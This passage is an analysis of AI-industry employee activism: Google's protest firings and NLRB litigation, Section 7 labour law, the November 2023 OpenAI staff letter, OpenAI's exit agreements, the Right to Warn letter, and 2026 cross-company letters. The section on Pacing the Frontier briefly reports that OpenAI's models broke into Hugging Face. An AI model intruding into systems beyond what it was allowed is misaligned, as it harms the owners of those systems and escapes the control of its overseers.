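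When the trial opened in August 2021, Google denied dismissing anyone for protesting. Its lawyer argued that doing so would have been legal anyway, because employees have no right to protest against their employer's choice of customers. He said he knew of no case in the board's eight decades that had gone the other way, according to Bloomberg's *Google says staff have no right to protest its choice of clients*. The board's lawyer replied that Google's stated commitment to ethics was a main reason these employees had joined, and that they wanted a safe working environment for their colleagues.

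The judge never ruled on the question. Berland had already settled privately, and the trial stalled over whether Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, had to testify, and over documents about the consulting firm. Some of the documents described "Project Vivian", an internal campaign that Google's director of employment law said was meant to convince employees "that unions suck". In March 2022 Google settled with six current and former employees. VICE's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that none of the dismissed workers got their jobs back and that the documents stayed private. Spiers, who had spent two years trying to return, called the settlement about as much of a victory as the board's process allows.

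### A union without bargaining rights

In January 2021 Google workers announced the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company and affiliated with the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Its membership started at just over 200, in a company of more than 130,000 employees, and later passed 1,000. It is a minority union, which *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) defines as one that workers join voluntarily but that cannot negotiate collective agreements.

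An American employer has to bargain only with a union that has majority support in a defined group of staff, usually shown in an election. Google could therefore decline to negotiate with the new union, although its members kept the same right to act together as everyone else. In 2023 a group of YouTube Music contractors voted 41 to 0 for the union. Google denied that it was their employer and refused to bargain.

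Majority support for a union across the company would probably not have given staff control over military contracts either, because US law requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but mostly leaves the choice of products and customers to management.

The union and the dismissed engineers also disagreed about the labour board case, which CWA had brought on their behalf. In March 2021 CWA stopped paying for the engineers' own lawyer, arguing that the board's attorneys could handle the case. The engineers then pursued the demands for Walker's testimony and the internal documents without the union, and those demands probably pushed Google to settle. When the engineers criticised CWA, it pointed out that they had accepted individual settlements while it was still litigating to establish that the law protects political and social advocacy. A union may want a precedent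 more than its members do, particularly members who have been out of work for two years.

### The Nimbus sit-ins and the end of the weapons pledge

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Protesters objected that the Israeli military could use these services against Palestinians. Google said the contract did not cover classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, notes that workers at both companies had earlier called for the contract's cancellation in an anonymous letter.

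On 16 April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people who refused to leave. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. The organisers said some of them had only been nearby, while Google said it had confirmed each person's part in the disruption. The contract that prompted the sit-ins continued, and some of the dismissed employees took their case to the labour board.

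In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. The pledge, which followed the Maven letter, had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security. The pledge may have kept Google out of some weapons work while it lasted, but management had written it and could withdraw it, and the people who had signed the letter could not enforce it.

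### What Section 7 protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act (1935) gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Section 8 forbids employers from interfering with that right, so dismissing someone for using it is illegal. Employees have this protection even without a union.

The National Labor Relations Act covers most private-sector employees but not independent contractors or supervisors. A supervisor is anyone, whatever their job title, who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or reward other employees, to assign them work, or to direct them and answer for the results. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947 because it thought employers were entitled to the undivided loyalty of those who act for them in dealing with staff. A company may therefore dismiss a supervisor for joining a staff protest, but not for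 refusing to break labour law on its behalf.

The Supreme Court later also excluded managers who make company policy. At an AI developer, these rules may leave the head of a safety team unprotected, though that person is often best placed to object. Timnit Gebru managed staff at Google, so she could have had difficulty using Section 7.

Employees' activity is concerted when they act together, when one acts with the authority of others, or when one tries to start group action. A conversation between two people can be enough. Ohr (2021), then acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), argued in *Effectuation of the National Labor Relations Act Through Vigorous Enforcement*, a memo to the board's regional offices, that some conversations about health and safety are inherently concerted, even if nobody has yet thought of acting as a group. The NLRB's *General Counsel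 Memos* page lists that memo as rescinded in February 2025. The rescission affected which cases prosecutors would pursue but did not change the Act or the board's earlier decisions.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978) is the main authority on what "mutual aid or protection" means in the National Labor Relations Act. Employees at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter that urged readers to oppose an anti-union clause in the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Court rejected the company's argument that the Act covered only employees' disputes with their own employer over things that employer could change. It held that employees may also support workers at other companies and appeal to legislators, courts and agencies to improve their position as employees.

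The aim must still connect to employees' interests as employees, and the Court accepted that this connection can become too remote. The board judges this objectively, so an employee's private goals do not matter. In *Alstate Maintenance* (2019), the board's majority took a narrow view and denied protection to an airport porter who had complained that a group of customers had not tipped. One reason was that tips were up to the customers, although tips made up most of the porters' pay.

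*National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1962, concerned eight machinists in an uninsulated Baltimore workshop. Several had complained separately about the cold, and the company had paid little attention. One January morning in 1959, when the furnace was broken and the temperature outside was as low as 11°F (−12°C), seven of the eight walked out together. The company fired them for leaving without permission.

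The Court ordered the company to reinstate the men with back pay. They were protected even though they had made no specific demand and the company was already repairing the furnace. Their protection did not depend on whether walking out was a reasonable response. The company also could not rely on a rule that would have required the foreman's consent for almost any walkout. The opinion lists conduct that the Act does not protect, including action that is unlawful, violent or in breach of contract, and disloyalty so serious as to be "indefensible".

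The disloyalty exception comes from a 1953 case usually called *Jefferson Standard*. During a contract dispute, some technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal because they had disparaged the company's product in a way that readers could not connect to any complaint about work.

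Workers who criticise their employer's product may lose legal protection even if they name the labour dispute behind the criticism. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against workers at a sandwich chain who had put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick staff. The posters said plainly that the workers wanted paid sick leave, but the court thought the attack on the product went too far.

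A disruptive protest can also lose legal protection. The Nimbus protesters refused to leave, unlike the Baltimore machinists, who walked out. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that a company could dismiss strikers who seized its factory, and Google would have a strong argument that occupying an executive's office was similar, even if the protest had been about pay. An employee who only stood nearby would have a better case, provided the protest's aim fell within the Act.

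If an employer cites misconduct, the board normally uses the *Wright Line* test to decide why the employer acted. The board's prosecutors must show that the employee took part in protected activity, that the employer knew, and that hostility to the activity contributed to the punishment. The employer can still win by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment without the protected activity. The same hypothetical question makes motive so hard to prove in the OpenAI cases, and it arises only if the activity was protected.

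### Three letters under this test

Suppose twelve technicians at an AI company's robotics lab write to management that a machine has twice struck someone, and ask for guards around it. Section 7 almost certainly protects them because they are acting together over their own physical safety, as the machinists did. They need not be right about the best remedy. If their supervisor also signs, the company could probably dismiss the supervisor for it, but the technicians would still be protected.

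Twelve researchers would have a much weaker claim to legal protection if they wrote that a model should not be released because it could help someone build a biological weapon. They too would be acting together, but mainly to protect the public. Their best argument would connect the danger to their own working conditions, for example if the release schedule left them too little time to test the model properly or managers had threatened people who recorded failed tests.

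Adding one sentence about workload may not be enough. The appeals court in *Eastex* thought that a largely unprotected document could not gain protection from a little protected material, and the Supreme Court left the question undecided. If the researchers published the letter, a court might also see it as an attack on the company's product, and it might reveal confidential test results. They would do better to send it to management first, include only claims they can support, and explain how the problem affects their work. Other statutes may also protect some of them.

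A letter asking the company to turn down a military customer is the hardest to defend. Google's trial raised nearly the same question, but the settlement left it unanswered. The signers could argue that they took their jobs because of a published promise not to build weapons, which made the promise part of the employment bargain. Their case would be stronger if the military contract changed their own duties, for instance if they had to work on targeting software or lose their jobs. Without such a link, the current board would probably side with the employer.

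Section 7 therefore protects AI staff best when they protest dangers to themselves. It clearly covered the 2018 walkout over harassment and employment contracts, but the Maven letter had a much weaker claim to protection. Yet the Maven letter did more to change what Google built. Its signers seem to have been protected by their numbers and by Google's reluctance to fight them, which are less dependable than a legal right.

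### The labour board in late 2026

An employee cannot sue an employer directly under Section 7. The employee, or someone acting for them, must file a charge with the board within six months. A regional office investigates, and the general counsel's staff decide whether to prosecute. Courts do not review a refusal to prosecute, which is why a change of general counsel mattered so much to Rivers, Duke and Waldman. If the case goes ahead, an administrative judge hears it, the board's members decide any appeal, and a federal court can enforce the order.

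The board can order reinstatement and back pay, minus what the employee has earned elsewhere, but it cannot impose punitive damages, and appeals can take years. An engineer on $400,000 a year who finds an equally well-paid job after three months would be owed about $100,000 plus interest, even if the case lasted two years. Each departure cost the firm $2 million in the earlier illustration, so back pay would add only 5%, and only if the firm lost. Reinstatement would matter more to a company trying to remove a critic, but the order may come after the disputed product is on sale.

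For most of 2025 the board could not decide cases. It needs three of its five members for a quorum, and it had only two after President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025. It regained a quorum on 7 January 2026, when two new members took office, according to the NLRB's *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026). A fourth, James Macy, joined in August. The board now has three Republicans, one Democrat and one empty seat.

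By custom, the board overturns precedents only with three votes, and Macy's arrival gave the Republicans that many. On 23 September, in *Lion Elastomers*, they returned the board to the *Wright Line* test for employees who are abusive during a protest (Nutter, *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity*, 2026). The previous rule had given more latitude to employees who lost their temper.

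In *A New NLRB Majority* (2026), the law firm Taft expects the board to overturn several more decisions over the next year or two, including *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 ruling that restricted confidentiality and non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. Reversing it would make it easier for companies to pay departing staff to stay silent, although the ruling never covered supervisors.

The labour board could lose its quorum again, because the Supreme Court has ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove the heads of independent agencies. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) points out that, with four members in office, two removals would stop the board from deciding cases. Employees would keep their legal rights, but an employer that lost before a judge could appeal to a board unable to rule.

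### Scarce talent as a source of power

If the law gives little protection to a protest about dangerous products, AI staff may still have power because their employers need them. Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, attributed the successes up to 2019 to a shared culture and the scarcity of AI specialists. In this account, bargaining power is the ability to harm the other side while withstanding the harm to oneself. A company that cannot replace its researchers suffers if they leave, and they can easily find work elsewhere. Newcomers to the field could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and one estimate put the world's supply of specialists as low as 22,400.

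Scarce workers can exert pressure only if they broadly agree, so a shared culture matters. AI researchers went to the same few conferences and had already signed open letters together about autonomous weapons. Belfield thought consumer-facing companies such as Google were also more exposed to public opinion than a contractor such as Palantir, which sells to a few large clients. He expected some of these advantages to weaken because more people were training in AI and a larger workforce might be less united. Employees also had few unions and many confidentiality agreements.

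Maven fits this argument well, but Google's modest financial stake could explain the result almost as easily. Most of the 20,000 people in the walkout were not AI specialists, so their numbers and the bad publicity probably mattered more than scarce skills. The engineers Google dismissed in 2019 had ordinary software jobs, and no wave of resignations followed. By 2024 the company had cut about 12,000 jobs in a single round, its stake in Nimbus was far larger than its first Maven contract, and its employees disagreed bitterly about the war in Gaza.

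The removal of the weapons pledge is harder to reconcile with the argument about scarcity. Belfield opens with a 2019 remark by Hassabis that individual researchers have a lot of power because there are not enough of them to go around. In 2025 companies were competing for leading AI researchers more fiercely than ever, yet Google dropped the pledge, and Hassabis co-wrote the post defending the change. A researcher can use scarcity to negotiate higher pay alone, but stopping a weapons contract requires many researchers to threaten to leave over the same issue.

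Belfield called the future unity of AI staff an open question, so the failures after 2019 do not refute him. But his argument can fit any outcome, because one can always say afterwards that a failed protest lacked unity. Testing it would require measuring unity beforehand, for example by asking staff confidentially whether they would resign over a particular contract.

Departures may also weaken the unity that later protests depend on. Belfield cites a small British survey as a sign of AI workers' commitment. In it, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. When Spiers settled in 2022, she said nearly everyone she had been excited to organise with had slowly left Google.

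## The OpenAI staff letters of November 2023 and June 2024

In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive, and they got their way within days. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote a letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public about dangerous systems. OpenAI had already granted much of their first demand, after one former employee refused to sign a contract.

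### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money but left the nonprofit's board in control, and investors had to accept that the founding charter always came first (Fortune, 2023). The board could therefore remove the chief executive without asking investors.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, a director, later testified that the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another director, confided his concerns to her. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Altman rejected that description. Both men testified in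 Elon Musk's suit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, in which the jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

By Monday staff had written to the directors, calling them incapable of overseeing OpenAI. The signers demanded that the board resign and reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit after losing his board seat. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* puts the initial count at around 500, including several executives. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

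In the text that Personnel Today quotes, the signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. That wording did not commit them to leaving, although Michigan Public (2023) reported that they would all quit.

Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and fellow director Tasha McCauley lost their board seats, but Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to remove Altman, kept his. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) reported that OpenAI confirmed the return on 29 November and announced an initial board of three, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft. Like the Google staff who walked out in 2018, OpenAI's employees did not gain a board seat.

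### Why the threat to leave was credible

Managers may doubt that employees with a fortune in equity will resign. Microsoft removed much of that doubt on the Sunday, when it promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Other companies were recruiting too, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Leaving would therefore cost employees much less than usual, and they could go with their colleagues.

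Equity also gave staff a reason to sign. OpenAI was preparing a sale that would let employees sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, according to Fortune (2023). If the company collapsed, there would be no sale and the shares might be worth nothing. Anyone who stayed while the others left would own shares in a company with almost no staff, so each new signature made staying less attractive and gave the remaining employees more reason to sign.

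The threat was still partly a bluff. Wccftech, summarising a Business Insider report, says Microsoft's offer was only verbal and one employee doubted it would cover the equity they would give up. Another said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. The Financial Times reported that the board was ready to test whether staff would leave. But even if only half the signers had left, OpenAI would have lost nearly half its workforce.

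The board also faced outside pressure from investors, who were considering legal action, and from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, which supported Altman wherever he ended up. The letter probably couldn't have succeeded so quickly without this pressure, and Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made it possible for them to threaten to leave together.

### Collective power against an oversight body

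Critics of the letter object that staff used their power against the people responsible for overseeing management. McCauley testified that the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it, and that its concerns included his resistance to oversight. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, told the same court that the replacement directors lacked the previous members' safety experience, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024, the directors who had challenged Altman were no longer on the board, though they might not have saved the team if they had stayed.

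Some signatures may also not have been fully voluntary. Several employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. Staff reportedly spent the weekend pressing Sutskever to change sides, and he did, signing the letter himself. McCauley testified that the board had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, was one of the few employees who did not sign the November 2023 letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) reports that Aschenbrenner agreed the board should go but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent replacement. Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal the company questioned him about his team's loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis. The account is his alone, but if it is right, refusing to sign carried more risk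 than signing.

The letter had 747 signatures. Only 23 employees had not signed, so colleagues could easily identify them. An employee who privately supported the board had good reason to sign anyway, which makes the 97% figure an unreliable measure of what staff believed. A secret ballot, like those in American union elections, would have measured opinion better. But it would have been a weaker threat, because nobody could have seen who was prepared to leave.

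The signers defended the letter as a way to protect both the company and its mission. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". According to the letter, OpenAI's executives had asked the directors to make way for a better-qualified board, and the directors had replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported both statements. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Employees may have sincerely believed this and also wanted the share sale to go ahead. The public evidence does not separate the two motives.

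Toner's account partly supports the defence. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported her saying in December 2023 that the board had acted over trust, not AI safety. Staff were therefore not overruling a finding that some model was dangerous. They also had little chance to judge the board's case, because its announcement contained none of the evidence in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever's private warning had helped persuade three other directors, but the four could not enforce their decision against a workforce that had never heard the reasons for it.

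### The exit agreements

OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave, but most who left could not then criticise the company. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing staff had to agree never to criticise OpenAI or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Vox, as quoted by Willison, said was likely worth millions of dollars.

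Business Insider reports that a California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". The secrecy term also barred people who had signed from telling the next person to leave what to expect, or looking for others who objected. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He stood to lose equity worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

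Kokotajlo disclosed his refusal on 11 May in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum. Vox published its investigation on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Kokotajlo kept his equity, and within a week OpenAI had promised to drop the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from them, unless the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

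In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman apologised and said he had not known about the equity provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI sweeping power over employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. But Hasnain notes that Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to accept the release within 60 days to keep any vested equity. Altman may have signed the documents without reading every clause, but Kwon's letter stated the condition plainly.

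The reversal was also incomplete. OpenAI told some former employees that it was releasing them from the agreement, but told others only that it did "not intend to enforce" it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had left in the company's nonprofit days, asked for permission before saying in public that OpenAI had released him, because he thought he might still have to keep the agreement secret. OpenAI also controlled the sales in which people could cash out their shares, so a former employee who feared exclusion from the next sale still had a reason to keep quiet. In at least two of these sales, former staff could sell up to $2 million in shares and current staff up to $10 million, according to CNBC reporting that Mowshowitz quotes.

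### The Right to Warn letter

After the Vox story Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo and went on to represent the group without charge. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, organised the letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which appeared on 4 June. It called on AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
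2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets are protected.
4. They will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

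The fourth principle depends on the second. The signers accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they argued, staff should stay free to go public. A company that disliked the fourth principle would therefore have a reason to build the process.

Of the thirteen signers of the June 2024 letter, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Five were current employees, four at OpenAI and one at DeepMind. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two former OpenAI employees. The current DeepMind employee, Neel Nanda, gave his name. He said that he had nothing to warn about and had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

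Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, called the fourth principle a serious mistake. He argued that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example concerns objections made inside the company, though, and Achiam mainly worried about confidential information leaving it.

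Casey Newton complained in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the group offered few details. He found only one specific allegation from Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times story, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft first denied this but later reversed its position, according to an August letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024). Confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but they also left outsiders unable to judge how serious the remaining concerns were.

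### What the companies conceded

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the company pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee, both of which it had set up before the letter. Google made no public commitment in response. No current Anthropic employee signed the letter, but Anthropic also changed its contracts.

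| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bar on criticism | Dropped the terms in May 2024 | Began removing similar terms on 1 June 2024 |
| 2. Anonymous process | Company hotline, opened in spring 2024 | Company hotline for breaches of its own safety policy |
| 3. Open criticism | Confirmed that staff may report to government agencies | Later stated that its agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing |
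| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure | No commitment | No commitment |

Both companies had made their concessions on the first principle before the letter. Neither hotline gave staff the route to an independent outside organisation that the signers had requested under the second principle. OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, but the policy did not settle how freely staff could talk to outsiders. Two years later, Korbak and colleagues were still asking OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety groups.

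On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers reported the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules forbid companies from impeding reports to it. They alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for such reports, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected that staff had to waive the whistleblower rewards Congress had created. The SEC has not announced any action.

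On 22 July, five senators wrote to Altman about the contracts and OpenAI's safety commitments. Kwon replied on 31 July that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, and that it had sent a further notice and updated its documents that month. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote the next day. A week later, Warren's office asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the handbook or the employment contract prevailed if they conflicted. The last question matters because a handbook's promise gives little protection if a signed contract overrides it.

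### What produced the concessions

The number of signers explains very little. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 letter were equal to about half of one per cent of the company's headcount in November 2023, and the former employees who signed could not threaten to resign.

Press exposure is the most likely cause of the first and largest concession. Kwon said OpenAI had known about the equity provision for about a month, yet Altman made no public promise until the day after Vox published its story. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) also credits media coverage and says that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. Anthropic's change, two weeks after the Vox story, fits the same explanation, though the company may have had other reasons.

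Publicity and legal risk are hard to separate, however, because the documents Vox published reached the public, former employees' lawyers and the regulator at the same time. Legal pressure best explains why OpenAI sent the second notice and updated its documents in July. By then, it faced a complaint and questions from senators. But OpenAI conceded little by assuring staff that they could report to government agencies, since federal rules already protected reports to the securities regulator.

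The reputations of those who had left probably made the story more credible. Kokotajlo had risked most of his family's wealth for the right to speak, so nobody could easily accuse him of seeking money. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, had resigned in the same week as the Vox story, when reporters were already asking why safety staff were leaving. Despite their reputations and the support of three eminent endorsers, there was still no commitment on the fourth principle, which would have limited a company's power to punish people for revealing its secrets.

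The letter is also weak evidence that a group protects its members from retaliation. Six of the seven named signers had already left the companies they were criticising. Nanda still leads a research team at DeepMind, but he had criticised neither his current nor his former employer. Outsiders don't know what happened to the four anonymous OpenAI employees.

Even if hundreds of OpenAI staff had signed the June 2024 letter, they might not have had as much power as the November signers. In November, the staff wanted the same outcome as their executives, their investors and Microsoft, and their equity would be worth more if they won. A mass demand for the fourth principle would have put them in conflict with all three. Microsoft would have had little reason to offer jobs to employees who insisted on the right to publish their employer's secrets, and without such an offer, the staff would have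 had much more to lose by resigning.

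## The cross-company staff letters of 2026

Staff of competing AI companies twice signed joint letters in 2026. In late February and early March, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse terms the Pentagon wanted, and both companies later signed contracts with it. In July, more than 1,100 people from across the industry asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request within hours.

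### We Will Not Be Divided

Anthropic would not let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon threatened to force the company to supply a model suited to military needs by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. It also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which can stop military contractors from using a supplier's products. It carried out the second threat, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

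While the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI, staff at the two companies published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing both uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the signers thought setting the companies against each other could work only if staff did not know where the others stood. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that a separate coalition of unions and worker groups at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made a similar appeal.

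The counts below come from The Decoder, WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* and The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. The New American is a partisan magazine, but its figures are consistent with TechRadar's total of nearly 1,000.

| Date in 2026 | Google signers | OpenAI signers |
|---|---|---|
| About 27 February | 175 | nearly 50 |
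| 28 February | 573 | 93 |
| 2 March | 691 | 96 |

When about 450 people had signed, roughly half had given their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The organisers had verified that all the signers worked at Google or OpenAI.

The number of OpenAI signatories barely changed after 28 February. Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that he shared Anthropic's limits, but by that date OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Altman said the agreement still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberately using its system to spy on Americans. An OpenAI alignment researcher and an OpenAI research scientist publicly criticised the deal. Other staff may have thought that signing had become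 pointless or riskier.

Google took longer to sign a deal. More than 100 of its AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same two limits. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, campaigned internally against a deal. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic and that senior managers insisted Google would not give in. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that Google was still negotiating on 27 April, when hundreds of its staff asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified military work. Google signed the deal after the staff made this request.

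The signers therefore failed at both companies, even though senior people at each had said they agreed. Neither company is known to have dismissed anyone for signing, but this is only mildly reassuring because about half the signers had hidden their names.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of only a few sentences, appeared on 28 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its signers wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical methods and forms of governance that could control the speed of automated AI research.

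The signatories did not ask their own employers for anything or ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause.

The list had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,293 by 30 July, according to Notebookcheck. By 2 August, Willison found 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. About 86% of the 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, and the letter had been circulating before that day, so the organisers probably collected most of the names in private. If so, nobody had to be the first public signer, which is also the main benefit of a conditional signature.

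A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the first day's list. It shows where the signers worked:

| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The signers were a small part of each company's workforce. A slightly later count by Andrew Trask, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, used LinkedIn headcounts to put the share at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, since some of the Google signers worked in other divisions.

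Senior people were much better represented. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed along with four of his co-founders. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. People who do not build models signed too, including a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive. Their signatures are better evidence of opinion inside the companies than of any technical hazard.

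SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) describes the organisers as a group of tech workers. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* names two outside nonprofits that supported them, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

### Checking names without exposing them

A list of signatures is worth little if anyone can add a name to it. Outsiders can check the named signers, and several well-known ones, including Neel Nanda of DeepMind and Dean Ball of OpenAI, confirmed on social media that they had signed. For anonymous signers, outsiders have to trust the organisers. On its first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 267 anonymous signers, 24% of the total, and listed only their employers.

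Organisers can confirm that someone works at a company by sending a link to a work email address or asking for a photograph of a staff badge. An email leaves a record on the employer's servers, which is risky at a company that searches internal messages for leakers. A badge photograph sent from a personal phone avoids that risk but gives the organisers proof of who signed. They can reduce the danger by deleting the proof once they have checked it, though signers have to trust that they did.

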